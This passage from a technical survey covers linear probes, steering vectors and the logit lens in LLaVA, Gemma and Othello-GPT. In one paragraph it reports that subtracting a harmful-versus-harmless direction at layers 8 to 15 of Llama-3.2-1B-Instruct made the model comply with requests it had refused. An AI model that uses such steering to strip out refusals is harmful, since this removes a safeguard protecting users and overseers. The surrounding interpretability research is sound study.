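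The construction guarantees a boundary but not a wide gap around it. Training widens the gap. If "yes" is correct and "no" is the only serious alternative, the training loss is log(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. At Δ = 1, "yes" is already the top prediction, but increasing Δ to 5 still lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.007.

The argument also gives a condition for separation just below the last layer. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final score is the score at layer l plus the contributions of the remaining layers:

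u · h(L) = u · h(l) + u · (everything that layers l+1 to L add).

The same hyperplane separates the activations at layer l as long as the later contributions don't reverse the sign. This is plausible for most inputs when three layers are left, but there is little reason to expect it when 25 are left. LLaVA's answers are clearly separated at layer 29 of 32, which fits this account.

### Other labels and other concepts

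If the labels are the correct answers instead of the model's own, perfect separation is no longer guaranteed. The hyperplane u · h = 0 misclassifies exactly the questions that the model gets wrong. Another hyperplane may do better, for instance if h encodes the correct answers but the model answers "yes" too often. The first version of the LLaVA study kept only correctly answered questions, which makes the two kinds of label identical and restores the guarantee.

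The guarantee also covers only two tokens at a time. For example, suppose three tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). This example leaves out normalisation, which does not change which logit is highest when all gains are 1. The first token has the highest logit when the hidden state is (4, 0), the second when it is (0, 4), and the third when it is (1, 1) or (3, 3). The third token's two points have the same average as the other two, (2, 2), so no line can separate the third token from the rest. "White" is therefore guaranteed to be separable from "black", but it may not be separable from all other answers taken together. An answer that the model can write with any of several tokens, such as "yes" and "Yes", can also have a boundary made of several flat pieces.

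Predicting the next word does not directly require the last layer to make other concepts linearly separable, such as whether a photograph contains a boat. In the middle layers, information about the boat can still help predict a word many positions later, because attention at later positions can pick it up. After the last layer there is no more attention, so the activation is used only to predict the next token. Information that does not affect this prediction may persist, since each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it, but training does not favor keeping that information easy to read.

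Some concepts affect which word comes next without being the next word themselves. For example, French text is likely to continue with a French word, so the language of a text should remain separable at the last layer even if every text continues with a different word.

### How steering shifts the logits

Adding αs to the last layer's activation changes the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits to

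Δ(α) = (u · h + α u · s) / r(h + αs).

For a small steering vector, r barely changes, so the shift is about α u · s / r(h). This shift is proportional to the steering strength α and to the component of s along u. A steering vector perpendicular to u does not affect the choice between the two words, even if it separates some other concept well.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the full effect. Let w_yes be (1, 0), w_no be (0, 1) and both gains be 1, so that u is (1, −1), which gives the same boundary as before. The difference-of-means vector s is (3, −2), and steering starts from the "no" activation (1, 2).

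| α | Steered activation | Logit difference | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −0.63 | 35% |
| 0.2 | (1.6, 1.6) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.41 | 80% |
| 2 | (7, −2) | 1.75 | 85% |
| 10 | (31, −18) | 1.93 | 87% |

The answer flips at α = −(u · h) / (u · s), which is 0.2 here. Beyond that, equal increases in α raise the logit difference by less and less, because normalisation cancels the growing length of the activation. The logit difference approaches 1.96, the value for s alone. At very high strengths, the steering vector outweighs the original activation so much that the model would give nearly the same output for any input.

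With a difference-of-means vector, u · s is the gap between the average "yes" score and the average "no" score. In the example the averages are 3 and −2, so α = 1 raises every score by 5 before normalisation. A "no" activation stays "no" only if its score is below −5, more than twice as far from the boundary as the average "no" score. If few "no" activations score that low, α = 1 flips nearly all of them, which would explain how one vector could remove almost every "yes" in the LLaVA study.

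The vector s also changes the logits of all other tokens, each by an amount that depends on the dot product of s with that token's column. A vector towards "no" raises the "no" logit on colour questions too. Whether "no" becomes the answer depends on how far it was behind the leading colour word.

### From one pair of words to a concept

The argument so far concerns a single pair of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, extend it to concepts that many pairs share, such as gender in "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They write the probability of the word y after the context x as proportional to

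exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where γ(y) is the word's column of the unembedding matrix. The vector λ(x) is the last layer's output at the last token, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) spells out.

Suppose that γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences point in one direction, γ_W. Park and colleagues prove that the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ(x) · γ_W times a positive factor. The same holds for every other pair, so γ_W acts as a linear probe for gender. They also prove that a suitable steering vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds for concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word starts with a capital letter.

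The direction used to steer the model generally differs from γ_W. If A is any invertible matrix, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves all probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine the ordinary angles between word vectors. Park and colleagues measure angles with an inner product based on Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the word vectors, and steer with Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular.

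Of 27 concepts tested in Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, 26 had a clear common direction in the differences between their word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed only from pairs of French and Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, so the language of a text is still readable at the last layer. In a steering test, the most likely continuation of "Long live the" was "king" before steering. It became "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 on, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

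Most pairs of unrelated concepts were also nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why the pairs might share a direction

The theorems assume that a common direction exists. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to explain why training would produce one. In their simplified model, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender.

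One source of a common direction is matching odds. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of female over male are the same for royal words as for ordinary ones. The log-odds of two words are the dot product of λ with the difference between their vectors, so

λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = λ · (γ("woman") − γ("man")).

The two difference vectors can then differ only in directions perpendicular to every such λ, so their projections onto the space these contexts span are equal.

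Real text rarely has such regular odds, so Jiang and colleagues also consider contexts that fully determine the concept. After a context that requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero, which no finite logit difference can achieve. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the word vectors. In a simplified version of the problem with fixed context vectors, Jiang and colleagues prove that the direction of this difference converges to the one that separates the contexts with the widest margin. All pairs share the same contexts, so their differences converge to the same direction. If the context vectors are also trained, from a suitable starting point, they align with this direction too.

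In simulations with three to seven concepts, the word differences for a concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In Llama 2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence lined up best with related differences between words, but much less closely than in the simulations.

### Why the theory stops at the last layer

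Both theories start from the formula exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), which applies only to the vector that goes into the unembedding matrix. Jiang and colleagues give every context its own freely trainable vector, so their model has no layers. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate activations.

In a real model, the final vector is a nonlinear function F of the activation at layer l. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are then (w_yes − w_no) · F(h(l)), and the boundary at layer l is the set of activations for which this is zero. That set may still be flat, but the output formula doesn't explain why it would be. The theory covers the last layer, while experiments on many concepts find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this gap as an open problem.

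In *Convergence of Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trace concept directions back to the input. Their main derivation treats the network as a series of matrix multiplications, W_L … W_1 x. In such a network, a hyperplane that separates two classes at the last layer always corresponds to one that separates them at the input. The derivation can therefore explain how a network amplifies an existing separation, but not how classes that are inseparable at the input become separable at a later layer.

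In the multimodal model Idefics2-8B, the direction for a concept changed less and less from one layer to the next, and its cosine similarity between neighbouring layers rose to about 0.95 near the last layer. A direction that works at the last layer should therefore still work a few layers earlier, but it may not work many layers earlier because small rotations add up.

### The logit lens as a fixed probe

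The logit lens tests directly how early the output directions begin to work. In terms of the residual stream, it drops everything that the later layers would add and computes the logits from

norm(h(l)) · w_v

for each token v. For the choice between "yes" and "no", this is the same as testing the last layer's hyperplane, u · h = 0, on the activations at layer l. Unlike an ordinary probe, it involves no training and cannot memorise labels. But it can miss a concept that is perfectly separable in another direction.

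In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its earlier layers, often misses information. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 on a sample text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. They attribute part of the problem to representational drift, in which the same feature may lie in different directions at different layers.

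The tuned lens corrects for drift by replacing h(l) with A h(l) + b before the final step. Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, trained so that the result matches the model's final predictions. On the GPT-Neo sample, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions well before layer 21. Because the correction is linear apart from the constant b, it can only reveal what a linear map can extract from the activation.

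### Predicting where steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to predict which concepts and layers would respond to steering. The main experiments were on Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model with layers numbered 0 to 25. For each layer, Billa counted how often the correct next token had the highest logit in the vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The table shows the results for five families of prompts. The last column gives the best accuracy after a small trained neural network altered the activation.

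| Family and example | Model's own accuracy | Best logit-lens accuracy | Best with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 77.8% | 71.1% (layer 24) | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic: "2 + 5 =" | 65.7% | 68.6% (layer 23) | 90.4% |
| Word change: "The opposite of hot is" | 62.3% | 51.2% (layer 24) | 64.7% |
| Analogy: "hot is to cold as big is to" | 71.6% | 45.1% (layer 24) | 62.9% |
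| Geography: "Paris is the capital of" | 60.1% | 28.0% (layer 25) | 100.0% |

Logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, at normalised depths of 0.69 to 0.92. For arithmetic, it was 0.4 per cent at layer 20, 26 per cent at layer 21 and 69 per cent at layer 23. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same late rise, as did Mamba and RWKV. The last two are not transformers, but they also end in an unembedding matrix, so they should show the rise if the output layer causes it.

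The figures for the last layer are less reliable. There, the logit lens is the model's own output step, so its accuracy should equal the model's. But on arithmetic the lens scored 57.3 per cent and the model 65.7, and on geography in a Qwen model the lens scored close to zero. Billa attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation, but the final normalisation belongs at this layer. The recorded activations may already have gone through it, in which case the lens applied it twice.

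To test steering, Billa picked a target answer in each family, such as "9" for arithmetic, and computed a difference-of-means vector between prompts with that answer and the rest. Billa then added the vector to the other prompts at each layer in turn. The target's probability tended to rise more at layers where logit-lens accuracy was higher, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five families. (A rank correlation compares the order of two lists and is 1 if the orders match.) Only four word-change prompts and three analogy prompts had the target answer, so those vectors are rough estimates.

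Both quantities rise with depth, which could explain the correlation even if they are not otherwise related. Adjusting for layer number left a correlation of 0.51 across all five families. The adjustment removes only a linear trend, and both quantities stay near zero for most of the model and then jump, so depth may still account for some of the remaining correlation.

Billa's comparison of ways to choose a layer is consistent with this. Steering every family at layer 24, the second-to-last, achieved between 79 and 100 per cent of the best possible effect. Steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, achieved at least 99.6 per cent. Choosing by accuracy improved on the fixed layer mainly for arithmetic and geography.

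It still does much better than the common rule of steering at the middle layers. In one demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 of Gemma made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same method at layer 13 had no effect.

The stronger result is that logit-lens accuracy tracks which concepts can be steered. Billa built matched sets of prompts for pairs of answers such as "Europe" and "Asia", and compared each pair's highest logit-lens accuracy with its largest steering effect. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, over up to 24 pairs. In Gemma, "Europe"/"Asia" reached a logit-lens accuracy of 41 per cent, and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. Both figures were zero for "ancient"/"modern".

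Many pairs are near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among pairs with an accuracy above 10 per cent, it fell to 0.52 in Gemma and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. Accuracy in Gemma also predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well (0.88) as Llama's own accuracy did (0.91). This suggests that much of the correlation comes from the prompts and words. If a model would hardly ever continue a prompt with "ancient" or "modern", its logit-lens accuracy will be low, and a steering vector must raise the probability of either word a lot to make it likely.

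"Even" and "odd" are an exception, with an accuracy of 27 per cent but almost no steering effect. When Billa multiplied their steering vector by the unembedding matrix, the target word ranked below 13,000th, which means the vector barely points towards that word's column in the matrix.

### Trained probes and the claim of nonlinear encoding

Billa also trained linear probes on the five main families. The probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including layer 0, but their accuracy was a poor predictor of where steering would work. For sequences, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering. For geography, the figures were 3.4 and 8.4. For arithmetic, however, choosing the layer by probe accuracy worked nearly as well as any method, with 11.3 points against 13.0.

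Unequal group sizes explain the probes' success everywhere better than Billa's suggestion that a space of 2,304 dimensions allows a hyperplane between any two groups. The number of dimensions explains perfect accuracy on training data, but these scores come from cross-validation, which tests each probe on examples left out of its training. If the probes distinguished target prompts from the rest, always guessing "the rest" would be right 88 per cent of the time for arithmetic, 90 for geography and 98 for sequences. An accuracy of 93 per cent would then be weak evidence of separation, and small differences between layers would be weak evidence of where the concept is clearest.

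The paper's explanation for why the logit lens recovers no answers in the middle layers is more doubtful. For sequences, geography and arithmetic, the small trained network had passed 50 per cent accuracy by layer 11, while the logit lens still recovered no answers. For word changes and analogies, the network passed 50 per cent only at layers 19 and 20, when the logit lens had already begun to work. Billa concludes that a concept only the network can recover is present but nonlinearly encoded, and that difference-of-means steering therefore cannot work.

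The network in this comparison is both nonlinear and trained, whereas the logit lens is linear and fixed. A concept stored along a straight direction would produce the same gap if that direction differed from the output direction. The score is also strict. "France" could have the highest logit of any country at layer 15 and still count as a failure if an unrelated token had a higher one.

The proper comparison is with a trained linear map, and Billa's tuned lens comes close. At layer 22 of Gemma, it raised accuracy on geography from the logit lens's 26 per cent to 70 per cent, so a linear map could recover much of what the logit lens missed there. Billa replies that the tuned lens moves the rise only two to five layers earlier and leaves a gap. But the tuned lens was trained on general web text, while the nonlinear network was trained on prompts from the test families. The network reached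 100 per cent on geography, where Gemma gets only 60 per cent right, so it had evidently learned something about the task that Gemma does not use.

The failure of steering at layer 13 is also inconclusive, because the later layers might not use a linear direction at that position. For example, attention might bring in the answer from another position at layer 20. Training a linear map on the same prompts as the nonlinear network would show how much of the gap is due to nonlinearity.

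Billa's one test on a concept other than a next word shows that simple vectors can also work in the middle layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, harmful and harmless requests were 98.8 per cent separable at the middle layer. Subtracting the corresponding vector worked at layers 8 to 15, and at layer 13 the model complied with requests it had refused before.

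## Board positions in Othello-GPT

The output layer explains why answer words separate late, but not where a model separates concepts it never has to output. Othello-GPT, which Khayatan and colleagues cite in support of near-linear separation in LLaVA, is a convenient test case. It outputs moves in the board game Othello, while the concepts of interest are the contents of the 64 squares. A short program can compute the correct label for every square after every move.

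### A model that never sees the board

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Lines can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, so one move can change discs on the far side of the board. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

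In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token. The model received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. Its main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal rather than which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

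Memorised games cannot explain the model's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracks the board or relies on many shortcuts about which moves tend to follow which. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at their best layer, but still about 25 per cent of the time on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model does represent the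 board, but in a nonlinear form.

### Why no plane separates black from white

The problem turned out to be the labels. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours at even-numbered moves. Black normally plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the player about to move owns the disc on E2 and the opponent owns the one on D1.

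Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels were more than 99 per cent accurate in the later layers of Othello-GPT.

The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But the translation is an exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose that an activation has one entry for the turn (1 if black is to move, 0 if white is) and one for ownership (1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, 0 if it belongs to the opponent). There are four cases:

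| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Activation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | (1, 1) | Black |
| Black | Yours | (1, 0) | White |
| White | Mine | (0, 1) | White |
| White | Yours | (0, 0) | Black |

These are the four points from the first section. No line can separate them by colour, because both colours have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). If the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, the line where the second entry equals 0.5 separates them.

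Steering with the black/white labels would also fail. If all four cases are equally common, the difference-of-means vector from white to black is zero, whereas the vector from "yours" to "mine" is (0, 1).

A probe with a hidden layer has no difficulty with colour. If t is the turn entry, o is the ownership entry and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then

ReLU(t + o) − 2 · ReLU(t + o − 1)

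is 1 for both white points and 0 for both black points. Nanda suggests that the nonlinear probes in the original study learned something of this kind. They would then have computed the colour themselves from two features that the model represents linearly.

A model could still represent colour linearly if it had a third entry equal to t × o, because a plane can separate the four points once one of them moves out along a new axis. The failure of the linear probes is therefore evidence that Othello-GPT has no such entry, or only a weak one.

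Nanda tested this account by training one black/white probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only. Within each set, the same colour always belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a linear probe should succeed. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. These directions largely cancel when a single probe is trained on all moves.

The account also explains why the failed probes were still right about three-quarters of the time. On average, about 47 per cent of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 73.5 per cent of the time (47 + 26.5), almost exactly the accuracy Li and colleagues measured in the network with random weights.

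Ownership is also the more useful concept for the model's task. When the board is described as "mine" and "yours", the condition for a legal move is the same for both players, so the model can use one set of weights for both. One neuron that Nanda examined seems to respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. These squares lie on a diagonal, so the pattern makes C0 a legal move whichever colour is playing.

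A researcher who chooses labels after the fact may eventually find some that a linear probe can decode just by trying enough of them. That is unlikely to explain this result, because a single change of labels worked for all 64 squares and on new games and, as described below, gave directions that can be used to change the model's moves.

### Accuracy by layer

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model and fitted linear probes at every layer with both sets of labels. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with that of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes. The last column comes from Nanda and colleagues, who applied the logit lens at each layer and checked whether the top move was legal.

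| After layer | Black/white/empty, linear (%) | Mine/yours/empty, linear (%) | Black/white/empty, nonlinear (%) | Top move legal, logit lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.2 | 88.8 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
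| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 |

With the mine/yours labels, the average number of misclassified squares falls from about six per board after the first layer to about one per three boards after the sixth, then stays level. The sixth of eight layers has a normalised depth of 0.75, so separability is high throughout the late range but does not peak at the last layer.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found the same plateau in the original type of model, with accuracies of 99.40, 99.48 and 99.43 per cent after the last three layers. Nanda and colleagues' figures also agree, except that their table lists an accuracy of 90.9 per cent before the first layer. The activation there contains little more than the latest move, so this row is probably shifted by one layer.

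The share of top moves that are legal, by contrast, keeps rising up to the output. This difference fits the argument that the output layer favours separation of the next token, since the model only has to produce moves. The rise starts much earlier than in Gemma, where the logit lens recovered no answers in the first half of the model. But the test is much easier here, because there are only 60 moves and any legal one counts as correct.

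The nonlinear black/white probes lose almost three points at the last layer, although ownership remains as readable as before. If those probes combine ownership with whose turn it is, the drop may occur because the turn has become harder to read. The model no longer needs the turn once it has computed the legal moves.

Other properties of the board become readable at different depths. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first layer's attention step, before its feed-forward network. This is expected because a square is empty if nobody has played there, and attention can copy the list of played squares to the current position in one step. Ownership becomes readable in later layers because it depends on every flip after a disc is placed. A probe for identifying the discs flipped by the latest move did best two layers before the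 end, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 97.1 per cent, against 96.3 at the last layer.

Attention patterns suggest where the model computes disc ownership. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all attention heads in the third and fourth layers attended only to the player's own earlier moves or only to the opponent's. In the last two layers, only about a quarter did.

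*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work in models trained on altered versions of the game, again with lower accuracy in earlier layers. The directions for different squares are also related. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Cao and colleagues trained a probe that treats the square and its owner as separate factors. It had 58 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes and was almost as accurate (99.2 against 99.4 per cent).

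### What a simple baseline already predicts

An accuracy of 90.8 per cent after one layer sounds impressive, but much of the board is predictable without working out any flips. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much. The method compares a probe's score with a floor, the score that a classifier reaches from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The corrected score is

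(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that only matches the simple classifier scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. Garg's floor measures how much the input reveals about the real labels. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity also subtracts a baseline, but that baseline measures how well a probe can memorise random labels.

For Othello, the accuracy ceiling is 100 per cent because the moves determine the board completely. Garg computed three floors from increasingly detailed information. A classifier given only the square's position and the move number was right 62 per cent of the time. Information about the last four moves raised this to 66 per cent. The third floor added whether anyone had played on the square, who had, and how long ago, which describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Accuracy was then 80 per cent for black/white labels and 81 per cent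 for mine/yours labels.

| Probe on Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Richest floor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe is less accurate than a classifier that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks the board. The linear mine/yours probe makes 92 per cent fewer errors than that classifier. Since the classifier accounts for everything except flips, the model must have computed most of their effects.

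The middle row probably understates how well a nonlinear probe can perform. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe reached 98.3 per cent accuracy, which would give a corrected score of about 0.9.

The correction also makes the rise across layers steeper. Hazineh and colleagues found accuracies of 90.8 per cent after the first layer and 99.5 per cent after the sixth. With a floor of 0.81, these correspond to corrected scores of about 0.5 and 0.97. The corrected scores are rough because the floor and the probes come from different games and models, but they suggest that about half of the effect of flips is readable after one layer and almost all of it after six.

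### Changing a square

A probe might recover the board from the model's activations even if the model doesn't use the board to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that their nonlinear probe showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out, so each wrong move counted as two errors.

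*Emergent World Representations* used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move, step by step, towards the desired probe output. Editing after the fourth layer and every later layer worked best. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12. On positions that no legal game can reach, where the model could not have relied on memorisation, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

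Nanda and colleagues replaced the search with ordinary steering. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a steering strength, to the residual stream at each layer.

| Change to the board | Errors without edit | Nonlinear edit | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
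| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a fixed direction gave an average of 0.10 errors per position, so it works at least as well as the more elaborate search. The direction a probe uses to read a feature can differ from the one the model uses to store it, but here the probe's direction served both purposes.

Most of these edits cover several layers because the next layer sometimes reverses a change made at only one, as Li and colleagues observed when they edited a disc. Attention can still read the original information from earlier positions, and the residual stream keeps earlier contributions that the edit does not remove. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers.

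Editing a single layer can be enough to change the model's predictions, depending on the layer. In a few case studies, Nanda reversed the ownership component of one square after the fifth layer, and the moves the model predicted as legal changed to match the edited board. In one game where this failed, the same edit after the fourth layer worked. The model usually still gave the newly legal moves a somewhat lower probability than the other legal moves, and the results depended on the strength of the edit.

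Hazineh and colleagues compared layers more systematically. For pairs of possible next moves in the same game, they edited the activation after one move so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would have produced. If the model uses that board, its predictions should become more like those for the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no visible effect in the last two layers, although probe accuracy there was at or near its highest.

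*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron in the feed-forward networks, using the true board to predict how strongly the neuron responds. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four successive questions explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square next to an opponent's disc with one's own disc beyond it.

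To test whether the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off those tied to one such pattern. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the matching move fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was mostly limited to moves made legal by that pattern, but it was rare even there, so the model must have other ways of finding the same moves.

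Singh and colleagues conclude that the first five layers mainly compute the board state and that the sixth and seventh use it to work out the legal moves. Editing the board state after the seventh layer is therefore too late to affect most of the neurons that use it. The board state stays readable because later layers only add to the residual stream and nothing removes that information.

In LLaVA, by contrast, steering from "yes" to "no" worked best at the last layer, because the concept was the output word itself. In Othello-GPT, ownership of a square affects the output only through further computation, so steering has to happen before that computation.

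Even in the middle layers, Othello-GPT can find legal moves without relying entirely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the logit lens gave exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 on, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and more often towards the end of the game. Simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares are left. But adding ownership directions in such positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model still uses the board too.

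### How far the result carries over

The labelling effect also appears in chess. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess-playing language models succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours" but not with "white" and "black". This supports the turn-taking explanation, though chess, like Othello, is a two-player game with strict rules.

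Evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help and often slowed learning.

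Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, depending on the pair of models, the games and the method. They take this as strong evidence that the models learn the board. However, these models had seen only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games they still predicted illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time. The similarity could also reflect the shared list of moves. Yuan and Søgaard did not test whether a linear probe can read the squares at each layer, so their study extends the finding about legal play, but not the one about linear separability, to larger models.

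How accurately a model represents the board also depends on its training data. Li and colleagues trained another model on about 140,000 games between human players. Its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probe was wrong about 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for the model trained on random games. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues (2024) in which a model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Human games cover far fewer positions than random ones, so a model can do fairly well on them without representing the board accurately.

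Even if the board can be read from a model's activations, the model may not use it when learning a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks and tested whether they treated identical boards alike. Nearly all the models' moves in Othello had been legal, but they made little use of the board in the new tasks.

Nanda gives several reasons for caution in extending the Othello result to language models. In Othello, the current board contains everything needed to find the legal moves, so an accurate board helps the model at every step. The model also has room to represent the board, since two directions for each of 64 squares take up 128 of its 512 dimensions, although some may overlap. A language model has to predict text on every subject, and most of that text has no single compact description from which the next word follows. Simple rules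 of thumb may often serve it better than a complete model of the situation.

These differences give less reason to expect the same layer profile in a language model. Othello-GPT uses the board state to predict every move, and only two or three layers remain after it has computed the full board. In a language model, a concept may matter for only a few words, and dozens of later layers can add larger contributions on top of it.

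The finding about labels is easier to transfer to other models because it depends on geometry, not on anything specific to Othello. If a concept is the exclusive-or of two linear features, a linear probe for it will fail however clearly the model represents each feature, unless the model also represents the exclusive-or along its own direction. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher has chosen a different concept from the one the model uses. Outside Othello, researchers usually have no rulebook to suggest a better one.

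## Truth, refusal and other concepts in text-only models

Researchers who study text often create their own labels by writing prompts that differ in one concept and as little else as possible. Many of the best-known results date from 2023 and come from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Later results from newer models only partly match them.

### Refusal, bias and the answer letters

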